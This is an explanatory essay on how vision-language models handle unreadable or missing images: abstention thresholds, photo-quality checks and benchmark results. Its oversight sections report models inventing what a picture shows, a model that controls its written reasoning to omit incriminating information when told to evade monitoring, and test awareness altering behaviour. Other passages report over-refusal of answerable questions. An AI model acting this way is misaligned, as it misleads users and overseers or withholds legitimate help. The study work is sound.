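If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right answer does good, and declining does neither, the system should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 2/3. At 0.54, it should decline in both cases. The right remedy raises the chance to 0.855, which is high enough to answer, but the wrong one raises it only to 0.57. A system that has only the 0.54 can't tell the cases apart, so it may ask a user in case B for another photograph and still have to decline.

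The model could apply both remedies, which gives 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90 in either case. Knowing the source of the failure is therefore most valuable when a remedy is hard to carry out, for example when the user has already left the place where they took the photograph.

### When the calculation fails

Sometimes no better image exists. If mud covers the digit on the sign, a sharper photograph won't help, and the system should decline to answer in case A however well the model reasons.

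The stages can also interact, because longer reasoning sometimes makes a model lose track of visual facts. If longer reasoning lowered the chance of a correct reading in case B from 0.9 to 0.8, the result would be 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 instead of 0.855.

The product also leaves out use failures. A new photograph corrects these mainly when the first one was poor. Vankadaru and DuTell suggest anticipating them by asking the question without the image to measure how strongly the model expects a particular answer.

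The system also needs estimates of both chances and of how much each remedy would improve them. Models can be trained to state separate confidences, but these aren't yet reliable. Kim and Moon found that most open models overestimate how much blur lowers their accuracy. A rough diagnosis can still help, as Ding and colleagues found when they matched remedies to their error labels.

### Why a sensible question draws out an answer

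A system has to recognise that something is missing before it can choose a remedy. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) tested this with MM-AQA, a benchmark of 2,079 questions. They took university-level science questions with images, as well as questions about long documents, and altered nearly half of the questions to leave them without a reliable answer.

With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-VL-32B declined only 1% to 5% of the unanswerable science questions. A prompt that warned of consequences for wrong answers raised the rate to 37% for GPT-5, 42% for Claude and 18% for Qwen. Their accuracy on answerable questions fell by 1 to 7 points.

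The table breaks down the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the science questions, with the warning and step-by-step reasoning.

| What the researchers changed | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|
| Question: asks for something the image can't show or doesn't contain | 51 of 65 (78.5%) |
| Question: has contradictory conditions or several defensible answers | 22 of 48 (45.8%) |
| Image: heavy blur, near-total darkness or black bars | 26 of 60 (43.3%) |
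| Image: masked, cropped or covered by a grey overlay | 21 of 80 (26.2%) |

Madhusudhan and colleagues argue that a model declines more readily when the problem is obvious from the form of the input, as when a question asks about a component that isn't in the diagram. When they masked parts of the image instead, the question still made sense, which implied that the picture contained the answer. The model could also reason from the parts still visible, so it may settle on an answer before it recognises that something it needs is missing. Extreme darkness or blur affects the whole picture, which makes the damage somewhat easier to recognise.

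The document results fit this explanation. Claude declined 86.4% of questions when pages or most of the numbers were missing, but only 37.6% when the researchers left the document intact and added a note that contradicted it. Declining may not be the best response to the note, because the original evidence is still in the document.

This explanation remains untested. The gap between the two kinds of image damage is 17 points, only about twice its standard error, and each category mixes several alterations. The language model that rewrote the questions may also have left odd wording that revealed which ones were faulty. A better test would pair the same masked image with a sensible question and a faulty one.

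Longer thinking helped only when it was about the evidence. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the three models declined 2% to 5% of the unanswerable science questions. When prompted to work out what evidence was present and what was missing before answering, Claude declined 62.8% of them, and its accuracy on answerable questions rose from 60.7% under the ordinary prompt to 64.3%. On documents, the same instruction led Claude to decline 82.8% of the unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 67.3% to 46.4%.

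### An "unknown" option that models rarely use

Models may answer because the question format seems to require an answer. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding "unknown" as an option to yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a picture. With three quarters of the picture blacked out, none of the seven open models chose "unknown" more than 9% of the time. With no picture, six never chose it, and InternVL3-8B chose it 11% of the time.

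Answering isn't always a mistake under these conditions. Without the extra option, the models were still right about 76% to 81% of the time on the blacked-out pictures, because the rest of a scene often suggests which objects it contains. But with no picture, their accuracy was 50% to 57%, compared with 50% for guessing.

When pictures had heavy random noise, Gemma 3 12B chose "unknown" 78% of the time and Qwen3-VL-32B 81%, while the other five models ranged from 0% to 16%. Those two also had the lowest accuracy on noisy pictures, at 54% and 60%, so choosing "unknown" was reasonable. But neither ever chose it when the picture was missing, so they seem to respond more to visible damage than to a lack of information.

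### Declining for the right reason

In more recent tests, He and Chen used unedited photographs with no such visible damage. Besides the open models, they tested three proprietary ones, all smaller members of their model families. The table shows how often four models declined to answer when simply asked the question, and how they judged the same questions when asked whether a viewer could reliably answer them from the image.

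| Model | Unanswerable: declines unprompted | Unanswerable: recognised when asked | Answerable: wrongly rejected when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0% | 86.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 9.9% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected nearly all the unanswerable questions, but it also rejected most of the answerable ones, which a score like PECS would penalise. GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.8-27B were much more selective. Asking such models first whether a question is answerable is a safeguard that takes little compute, but its value depends on how common unanswerable questions are. If 50 of 1,000 questions were unanswerable, GPT-5.4-mini would catch about 45 of them and wrongly reject about 94 of the other 950.

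Choosing a remedy also requires identifying why the question can't be answered. He and Chen labelled each unanswerable question with one or more gaps in the evidence. In 52% of cases, the relevant detail was too small or lacked resolution, so a closer photograph might help. In 44%, something hid the detail, which calls for another angle. The detail was outside the frame in 11% of cases, and text was unreadable in 11%. A new photograph is unlikely to help when the object isn't in the scene (10%) or the question needs outside knowledge (2%).

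A model can decline correctly and still give the wrong reason. One method that He and Chen tested on Qwen2.5-VL-3B uses a classifier to detect unanswerable questions. It starts the response to those questions with "Sorry, this question is unanswerable, because" and has the model finish the sentence. With this method, the model chose correctly between answering and declining 81% of the time. But only 26% of its responses contained either a right answer or a correct explanation of what was missing, compared with 30% for the unmodified model. A user who follows a wrong explanation might retake a photograph from closer up when it needed a different angle.

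### Recognising that another view is needed

*Seeing Isn't Knowing* tests whether models can choose a better view of a simulated room. In one part, furniture hides an object to varying degrees, and for some questions the correct response is that the answer can't be determined. The table shows six of the eight models.

| Model | Answerable questions: right | Unanswerable questions: declined |
|---|---|---|
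| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.3% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.8% | 49.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.2% | 8.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 62.9% | 8.3% |

According to the paper, models often get better at declining unanswerable questions by becoming more cautious on all questions. GPT-4o, for example, declined the most unanswerable questions and did worst on the answerable ones. When prompted to check whether the object was visible, GPT-5-mini declined 30.4% of the unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell to 54.7%. Gemini 3 Flash is an exception and did well on both kinds.

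In the other part, the camera stands closer to one of two similar objects, so that their apparent sizes are misleading. When asked which of five views would best settle which object was larger, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 70.9% of the time. In a second task, it first had to give the true relation or decline, and it could choose another view only if it declined. It succeeded in 28.5% of cases. Random choices would succeed in 30%, because a quarter would give the right answer at once, and another quarter would decline and then find the right view a fifth of the time:

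$$0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.30.$$

GPT-5.4 answered correctly at once in 15.6% of cases and declined in 16.7%. If the remaining successes came from choosing a view, it chose the right one in about 77% of the cases where it declined. Its main weakness was therefore in noticing that it needed another view. (The same calculation isn't possible for Qwen2.5-VL-32B or InternVL3-8B, whose published scores on the second task are lower than their shares of immediate right answers.)

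A second view also helped more than extra information about the first. It raised the share of answers matching the true sizes from 25% to 51%, while a depth map raised it only to 33%. Probes on Qwen2.5-VL-7B could easily recover which object looked larger, but did barely better than chance at recovering which one actually was. If the hidden states don't contain that information, thinking longer about the same view is unlikely to help much.

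After training on such scenes, Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined to answer in 86.2% of the misleading cases and answered correctly in the other 13.8%. It had mostly learned to treat the view as unreliable, which would still be useful in a system that can move the camera.

### Checking the photograph first

A separate check can reject a poor photo before the VLM answers. *Configurable Multi-Stage Vision Pipeline for Crop Disease and Pest Diagnosis* (Ganesh, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2026) studied such a check in FarmerChat, a service that farmers send photos of their crops to. GPT-4o checked each photo for ten problems, including blur, poor light and the absence of a plant. It rejected 46.8% of the 821,787 photos it judged. In five recorded runs, the check took 6 to 8 seconds and cost just over a cent per image.

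Ganesh and colleagues trained a small image network to copy GPT-4o's decisions. It takes 12 milliseconds, and its F1 score for agreement with GPT-4o's rejections was 86.9%. Its accuracy at identifying unusable photographs could differ, because GPT-4o sometimes gave different verdicts on the same image. The researchers have not yet measured how many rejected photographs were good enough for a diagnosis.

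That number could be large. Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025) tested four models on photographs of household products taken by blind and low-vision people in *It's trained by non-disabled people*. The best model, GPT-4.1, identified 98% of products correctly in good photographs and 75% in photographs with blur, bad framing, rotation or other flaws. A check that rejected every flawed photograph would therefore block three correct descriptions for each wrong one it prevented. Since 75% is above the 2/3 threshold from the road sign example, the model should answer under that threshold. If the product is a medicine and a mistake does nine times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold is 90%, and the system should ask for another photograph.

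Users may also find it hard to take another photograph. Garg and colleagues surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people, many of whom said that taking a good photograph was the hardest part of using these tools. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) reports that Be My AI, an app for blind users, told people that a picture was blurry or cut off but not how to move the camera.

Ganesh and colleagues fine-tuned a VLM, Qwen3-VL-4B, to request the specific photograph it needs, such as a close-up of the centre of a maize plant to check for armyworm larvae. It requested another photograph for 57.5% of all test images, including 1,288 of the 2,452 (52.5%) where it had already identified both the crop and the problem. An agronomist might want the extra photograph for confirmation before recommending a treatment, but a request is a weak sign that the model's first answer was wrong.

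### Image checks compared with internal signals

An image check is the better choice when an image is obviously damaged, regardless of the question, as with a black frame or a photograph of the inside of a pocket. It works with proprietary models whose hidden states are inaccessible, and it can prompt the user for a better image while the object is still in front of the camera. Its threshold is also easy to adjust, which matters in FarmerChat because the system rejected 45% of submissions from India and 18% from Kenya.

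But an image check doesn't take the question into account. A blurred photograph may still show a car's colour, and a sharp one may not show its number plate. That is why the VLM's hidden states revealed which of He and Chen's questions were answerable, while the image alone did not. When answerability depends on the question as well as the picture, an internal signal is better if the operator can access the model and has enough labelled examples from the intended use.

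He and Chen also trained two Qwen2.5-VL models to act on this signal. The models write a marker for "answerable" or "unanswerable" before responding, and a small added classifier reads their hidden states. The share of correct decisions to answer or decline rose from 57% to 86% for the 3B model and from 59% to 89% for the 7B model, with almost no loss on ordinary visual questions. Most of the benefit came from learning to write the marker. In the 7B model, the marker alone classified 88.3% of questions correctly, and adding the classifier didn't change that figure. On two outside benchmarks, the 3B model classified only 54% and 55% of questions correctly, so an operator can't assume the method will work on unfamiliar material.

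*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* instead trains models on questions paired with blank or wrong images and rewards them for declining. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the rate at which they answered as if they had the right image fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The trained models also wrongly declined some questions with the right image, at a rate that was hard to predict. It ranged from 3.5% to 25% across four runs on the same model that differed only in their random seed. This training suits services where users may attach the wrong file, which a check for blur would miss, but it doesn't teach a model to judge whether a poor photograph of the right object is good enough.

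A blur check or a general doubt signal can't separate case A from case B on its own, but the two together might, though none of these studies tested the combination. When the answer is doubtful, the system could ask for a new photograph if the current one is poor. If the photograph is clear, it could let the model think longer, then decline to answer if the doubt remains. This would still miss a confident misreading, and it would waste time when the detail is hidden in an otherwise sharp photograph.

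## Oversight and honest reports of what was seen

A person or program that oversees a model often has the model's written reasoning but not the picture. The text is enough to catch a bad inference, such as a division done the wrong way round. But if the model misreads the 50 on a road sign as 60 and calculates correctly from there, the overseer needs the picture to find the error.

To decide what to check, an overseer needs to know where a model's errors come from. Rereading the model's steps will catch many of the errors if it mostly reasons badly, but if it mostly misreads the pictures, someone has to check the pictures themselves.

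A model can also give a right answer and misreport its evidence. Suppose it can't read one bar in a chart, guesses 40 because similar charts usually show about 40, and writes "the chart shows 40". The true value may be 40, but the model didn't read it from the chart and would have written 40 even if the true value had been 70. An overseer who uses this report to check a database entry of 40 will wrongly think that the chart confirms the entry.

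### What monitors of written reasoning can catch

Some developers use AI monitors to read their models' reasoning. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. In conversations representative of real use, its monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3, an earlier model, and 2.1% from GPT-5 Thinking as deceptive. On a labelled test set, about 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught about 84% of the deceptive conversations.

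Such a monitor can catch a model that writes "I can't read this label" in its reasoning and then gives the user a value. It has much less evidence to use when the false observation is already in the reasoning, like the hidden collision that Gemini 2.5 Pro described in TRAPSBench. The answer then agrees with the reasoning, so nothing in the text reveals the error.

Giving the monitor more of the model's text doesn't solve this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) compares monitors that read only the reasoning, only the actions and final outputs, or everything the model generated. Monitors with access to the reasoning did substantially better than those limited to actions and outputs. But even a monitor that reads everything has only what the model generated, and a false observation can be consistent with all of it.

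Written reasoning may also become less revealing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they are better evidence of what Astra can do than of how it usually behaves.

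### One blurred label in a scientific figure

Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, tested whether models admit that they can't read part of a picture. They took 250 bar, line and pie charts from scientific papers and blurred one piece of text in each test image until it was unreadable. Without mentioning the blur, they then asked a question that depended on the blurred text, such as which label appears in the second legend entry.

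GPT-4o judged separately whether each response admitted a problem and whether it gave a specific answer. A single score would hide the difference between a guess with a warning and an invention, as these invented responses show:

| | No specific answer | Specific answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Admits the problem** | "The label is unreadable." | "The label is blurred, but it is probably 40." |
| **Doesn't admit it** | "The legend has three entries." | "The label reads 40." |

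The researchers also distinguished text that a reader can infer from text that can't be recovered. If an axis is marked 0, 20, a blur and 60, the missing number is almost certainly 40, and a model that refuses to say so is being too cautious. If the blur covers a dataset's name, the rest of the chart may give no clue. Human reviewers confirmed 228 unrecoverable targets and 215 inferable ones. The table also includes a score out of 100 for how well each model described the intact figures.

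| Model | Description score | Unrecoverable text: admits the problem | Inferable text: specific answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6 | 8% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2 | 71% | 66% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.4 | 19% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.8 | 15% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.9 | 7% | 22% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 74.4 | 7% | 24% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.1 | 8% | 14% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 62.2 | 5% | 15% |

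GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro described figures about equally well, but the rates at which they admitted that they couldn't read something differed by 63 points. How well a model describes clear figures therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will admit that it can't read something.

GPT-5.2 gave a specific answer in 96% of the cases where the text was unrecoverable. It reported a problem in only 8% of them, so it must have answered without warning in between 88% and 92%. In one case, the blur covered "Academic Funding" and GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", a category that wasn't in the chart. Across all eight models, only 5% to 14% of the specific answers about unrecoverable text were right.

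The last column leaves out cases where a model gave no specific answer, so a model that answered only the easiest questions could score well. It also doesn't show whether the model presented its answer as an inference. For the blurred axis number, "the label is blurred, but the spacing implies 40" is an honest report, while "the label reads 40" gives the correct number but falsely implies that the label was legible.

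The form of the request also affected how often models reported the problem. GPT-5.2 did so 23% of the time when asked to describe the whole figure, but only 8% when asked directly about the blurred text. Gemini's rate rose from 59% to 71% with the direct question. Oamen and colleagues suggest that direct questions push most models towards a definite answer, perhaps because the models are trained to be helpful. They acknowledge that the benchmark can't separate this pressure from limits in the models' vision.

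The paper justifies using GPT-4o as a judge partly by citing an agreement score of 0.91, but that score measures how well people agreed with one another when rating descriptions, not how reliably GPT-4o recognised admissions. Small differences between models may therefore mean little, though judging errors are unlikely to explain a gap of 63 points.

### Tests with the picture missing

In a more extreme test, some developers ask the model about a picture without providing it. For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts, and measured how often the responses were deceptive. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025), which covers GPT-5.2, repeats the test with strict and lenient answer-format requirements.

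| Card and answer format | Earlier model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | o3: 87% | GPT-5 Thinking: 9% |
| GPT-5.2, strict format | GPT-5.1 Thinking: 34.3% | GPT-5.2 Thinking: 88.8% |
| GPT-5.2, lenient format | GPT-5.1 Thinking: 34.1% | GPT-5.2 Thinking: 54% |

OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks with important content removed, including questions about unavailable images, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The 9% result therefore shows that training can teach a model to admit when content is missing, but not that the model will also admit when it can't read one label in a picture.

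The two cards may have scored responses differently. The later one describes the measure as whether the model attempts an answer, so the rise from 9% for GPT-5 to 34% for GPT-5.1 may partly reflect a change in the test. The comparison between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 is more reliable because both models took the same versions of the test.

OpenAI attributes part of GPT-5.2's high rate to prompts such as "Only output an integer", which the model obeyed instead of abstaining. The lenient format lowered its rate by 35 points, but GPT-5.2 still did worse than GPT-5.1, whose rate hardly depended on the format. Operators can reduce the conflict between following the format and abstaining by allowing a response such as "unreadable" wherever they ask for a number.

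GPT-5.2 did much better in ordinary use, where OpenAI's monitors found deception in 1.6% of its responses, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. A model can therefore have a low overall rate of deception and still often invent details about missing images, especially if few users forget to attach them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a broader test for missing inputs, according to the summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*. In it, 500 prompts refer to absent attachments or contain unfilled placeholders, and another 500 ask for work that requires tools the model doesn't have, such as running code. The two sets test separately whether the model invents the contents of an input and whether it pretends to have an ability.

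The section on deceiving users in the newer GPT-6 Astra card covers false claims about coding work and an unavailable search tool, but not missing images. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge the missing search tool ten times as often as Astra did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI calls the test very simple, and a model that passes it could still invent the value of a blurred label.

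### Concealment or uncertainty

A model that doesn't mention a problem may still have detected it internally. The TRAPSBench steering experiments support this explanation when the problem is missing evidence, as does He and Chen's finding that models recognise many unanswerable questions only when asked whether they can be answered. A stronger claim is that a model detects a contradiction between a picture and a text but hides it to agree with the text.

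Eldagla, ElShafei and Anter argue against the stronger version in *Uncertainty, Not Concealment* (2026). They gave four open models a chest X-ray with a written report and asked whether the image supported the report, contradicted it or was inconclusive. Some reports belonged to the X-ray, while others conflicted with it, for example by describing an abnormality when the X-ray was normal.

No model answered "contradicts" for a conflicting report. Qwen2-VL-7B answered "supports" at least 99% of the time. The smaller LLaVA model gave no valid verdict in 61% to 79% of cases, so its 0% rate of "contradicts" answers is less informative.

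The researchers then ran three tests to separate concealment from uncertainty, the last two only on InternVL2-8B:

1. **Probing.** They trained linear probes on the hidden states to tell matching pairs from conflicting ones. The AUROC was between 0.638 and 0.654 for the four models. BiomedCLIP, a simpler model that scores how well a medical image fits a text, reached 0.595 in the comparison with InternVL2.
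2. **Steering.** They steered the model towards its average hidden state for conflicting pairs and away from the average for matching pairs. If the model were concealing a contradiction, this might bring it out. "Contradicts" stayed at 0% at every strength, while "inconclusive" rose from 8.5% to 16.9%.
3. **Forced choice.** They removed the "inconclusive" option. The model then answered "contradicts" for 3.0% of normal X-rays with abnormal reports and for none of the abnormal X-rays with normal reports. It also gave that answer for 1.3% of matching pairs.

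InternVL2 also attended slightly less to the image when the report conflicted with it (AUROC 0.438). Eldagla and colleagues conclude that the models register the mismatch as uncertainty and rely on the text, but have no definite contrary answer that they could disclose.

The evidence that the models register the mismatch at all is weaker than it looks. The matching set has 738 pairs, which is exactly the number of normal and abnormal X-rays in the two conflicting sets used for the probe. If these are the same X-rays, as the numbers suggest, the reports divide like this:

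| | Normal report | Abnormal report |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pairs | 257 | 481 |
| Conflicting pairs | 481 | 257 |

A classifier given only the report text could label every normal report a conflict and every abnormal report a match. It would be right for 481 of the 738 pairs in each row and have an AUROC of 0.652, about the same as the probes. The comparison with BiomedCLIP doesn't rule out that the probes also rely on the text alone, because BiomedCLIP scores how well an image fits a text without learning which kind of report is more common among conflicts. Eldagla and colleagues leave a text-only control to future work.

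The same imbalance affects the steering test. The added direction may partly represent "normal report" instead of "conflict". If so, its failure to produce "contradicts" is weak evidence about concealment. The rise in "inconclusive" may also amount to only five answers, since the published percentages are consistent with a sample of just 59 pairs.

Forced choice between two options avoids the problem with the direction, but a model that strongly tends to agree with the text could still choose "supports". The researchers also didn't check whether the models could read the X-rays without a report. If InternVL2 can't tell a normal chest from an abnormal one, it has no finding to conceal and perhaps no reason to be uncertain.

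The study covers one medical domain and runs its full set of internal tests on only one model. The researchers describe the attention result as correlational and the steering direction as coarse. Their results are evidence against an easily elicited contradiction in the model, but they don't establish that the model was uncertain rather than simply failing to see the conflict.

### What would count as an honest report

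Suppose a report describes pneumonia and the X-ray shows clear lungs. The model answers "supports". Whether this is dishonest depends on what the model holds internally:

| What the model holds | Honest report | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| A definite reading of clear lungs | "The image contradicts the report." | Getting the model to disclose its reading |
| A sign of mismatch, but no definite reading | "I can't confirm the report from this image." | Getting the model to express its uncertainty, or to look again |
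| No sign of a mismatch | "The image supports the report", which is sincere but wrong | Better vision or a better image |

Pressing a model to disclose its reading can recover the right answer only in the first case. In the second, it might make the model state a contradiction it has no basis for, which would be a different kind of false report.

The cases may also vary by task. Steering recovered the seen colour in a few wrong answers about the blue banana, so the model probably did hold a definite alternative there. A blurred dataset name may have no alternative reading, in which case the honest report is that the label is unreadable. Evidence that a model has an unexpressed signal that information is missing is therefore compatible with Eldagla and colleagues' claim that it has no contrary answer.

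Honesty about evidence also requires more than avoiding known falsehoods. If a model says it read a number from a picture, the number should depend on the picture. The responses that *Mirage Probes* looks for fail this test even when they are correct. A model also fails it by claiming to have checked the picture again when it has only continued its earlier text.

### A probe or the model's own words

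A model's admission that it can't read something is usually worth acting on, because checking it takes little effort. The absence of such an admission is much less informative. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions depend on an unreadable label, and a model never calls a readable label unreadable. If it admitted the problem as often as GPT-5.2 did in the blurred-figure study, it would give no warning for 92 of the 100. When an overseer saw no warning, the chance that the label was unreadable would be 9.3% (92 of 992), hardly lower than the original 10%. At Gemini's rate, the chance would fall to 3.1% (29 of 929).

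These rates may not carry over from tests to ordinary use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator examined the model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts, those states connected an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. A model that recognises a missing-image test might admit that the image is missing more readily than it would with a user.

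A probe doesn't depend on whether the model answers, on the answer format or on how the request is worded. But it requires access to the model's hidden states, and it can miss a confident misreading or learn a shortcut, such as relying on the kind of report that comes with an X-ray.

Neither the model's own report nor a probe is reliable enough to settle what a picture shows. When the model reports no failure to see, a probe is a better guide than that silence if it has beaten a text-only control and worked on pictures like those in the intended use. Without those checks, a low probe score is no more reassuring than the model's silence. If the model reports a failure to see or the probe score is high, the overseer should look at the picture again or consult a second model that sees the picture but not the first model's answer.

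When neither indicates a problem, the overseer still needs to check a random sample of the model's observations against the original pictures. If all 60 observations in a sample are correct, the overseer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the model's observations are false.
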